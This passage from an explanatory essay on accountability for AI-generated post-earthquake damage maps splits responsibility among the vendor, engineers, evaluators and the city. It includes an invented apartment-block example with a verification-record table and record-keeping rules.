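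The software company could reasonably be held responsible because it sees how the tool performs in many disasters and can correct a fault for every customer at once. NSPE argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A licensed engineer inside the company would have the time and access that the city's reviewer lacked. However, that engineer would still need the power to stop a release, and could not know whether a city would use the map to plan shelters or to send people home.

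New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, may put more pressure on companies. They treat software as a product, so an injured person will have to prove that a defect in the software caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. But the rules distinguish software from information, so a company that delivers only a finished map may have a stronger defence than one that sells the program. Strict liability could discourage groups that make free maps after disasters. It would be fairer to hold these groups to accurate claims about their maps than to make them liable for every false clear.

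The deploying organisation decides how to use the result, where to set the threshold and how many inspectors to send. An engineer can recommend a lower threshold, but only the organisation can fund the extra inspections. In the hypothetical town of 10,000 buildings, lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity to 80% would flag 2,530 more buildings. Inspecting them would take about 843 hours at 20 minutes each and would reach 370 more unsafe buildings, or one every 2.3 hours.

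A small town may not have anyone who can judge a model, and its officials may be under strong pressure to reopen buildings. Those are good reasons for the state or national government to help, but not for relying on a map that nobody has checked. The town can still keep every cleared building on the inspection list.

An independent evaluator has less reason to defend the tool, especially if a regulator chooses and pays the evaluator. The evaluator can test the tool's general accuracy before a disaster and inspect a random sample of cleared buildings afterwards. But an evaluator who finds that 6% of the sample is unsafe still won't know which uninspected buildings are unsafe, and so can't answer for a particular apartment block outside the sample. The evaluation also achieves little if the city can ignore it. A contract could prevent this by forbidding the city to rely on the tool's clearances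 for re-entry until the evaluator has reported on the local sample.

Each party should answer for what it controls. The company should answer for its accuracy claims and for known faults it didn't disclose, and the evaluator for the quality of the test. An engineer who has examined a structure should answer for the conclusion about it. The deploying organisation should answer for its use of the tool, including any failure to check it, because it can always stop using the tool. In the apartment example, the city therefore bears most of the responsibility, but the engineer is also at fault for signing a memo that an afternoon's review could not support.

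Dividing responsibility makes it easier for each organisation to blame the others, so the city should name one official who can stop the use of the map. That official needs the sample results, and the engineer must be able to contact the official quickly. NSPE's code of ethics requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when someone overrules them and endangers life or property. That protects the public only if the authority has the power to act and the engineer can report the problem without losing the next contract.

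### What the verification record should contain

If the apartment block collapses, investigators will need to know what each person had seen before the decision. PEGNL requires engineers to record the tool's version, its role in the work and how they validated it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors adds the data inputs and outputs. A useful record would also cover the decision and the reviewer's power to change it. This invented example shows what the city could have written down.

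| Entry | Example for the apartment block |
|---|---|
| Tool and purpose | Version 3.2, supplied for choosing which buildings to inspect first |
| Source data | Image with 30 cm pixels, taken 26 hours after the earthquake; building outlines from 2021 |
| Result and threshold | Damaged fraction of 0.02; the city flags buildings at 0.10 |
| Earlier test | Found 41 of 60 unsafe buildings, according to ground inspections; none was taller than three storeys |
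| Local sample | Inspectors visited 260 of 300 randomly chosen cleared buildings and found 16 unsafe |
| Evidence on this block | No visit, no drawings, one report of cracks from a resident |
| Review | One engineer, four hours for the whole map, no power to order visits |
| Objection | The engineer asked for a visit on day five; the emergency office refused |
| Decision | The head of the building department allowed re-entry on day six |
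| Review date | After any strong aftershock or new report of damage |

Several entries were reason enough to stop the decision. The tool had no track record on tall buildings, a resident had reported cracks, and the city was sending people home on the basis of a map meant for choosing which buildings to inspect. An accuracy figure alone would not have revealed any of these problems.

People should complete the record before they know the outcome, and the system should keep every earlier version. Otherwise, someone could add or remove a warning after a collapse. When a reviewer disagrees with the tool, the record should show both results, because replacing the tool's result with the reviewer's would hide an error that the developer needs to know about.

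Someone outside the project should also be able to repeat the calculation. Engineers and Geoscientists BC suggests running a range of test cases and recording the inputs and outputs. For a tool that keeps learning, engineers may have to repeat the validation each time they use it. The city should therefore keep a copy of the exact version it used, or require the company to keep one.

British Columbia's engineers must keep their records for at least ten years after a project ends. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although other laws may require longer. Researchers published their check of the Turkish health facility maps more than two years after the earthquakes, so a city that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then.

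In the first hours after an earthquake, nobody will have time to complete every entry. The emergency office could start with the tool's version, the time the image was taken, the permitted use and the name of the person who can withdraw the map. It could add the sample results as inspectors report them. Until those arrive, the only permitted use should be deciding where to send people first.
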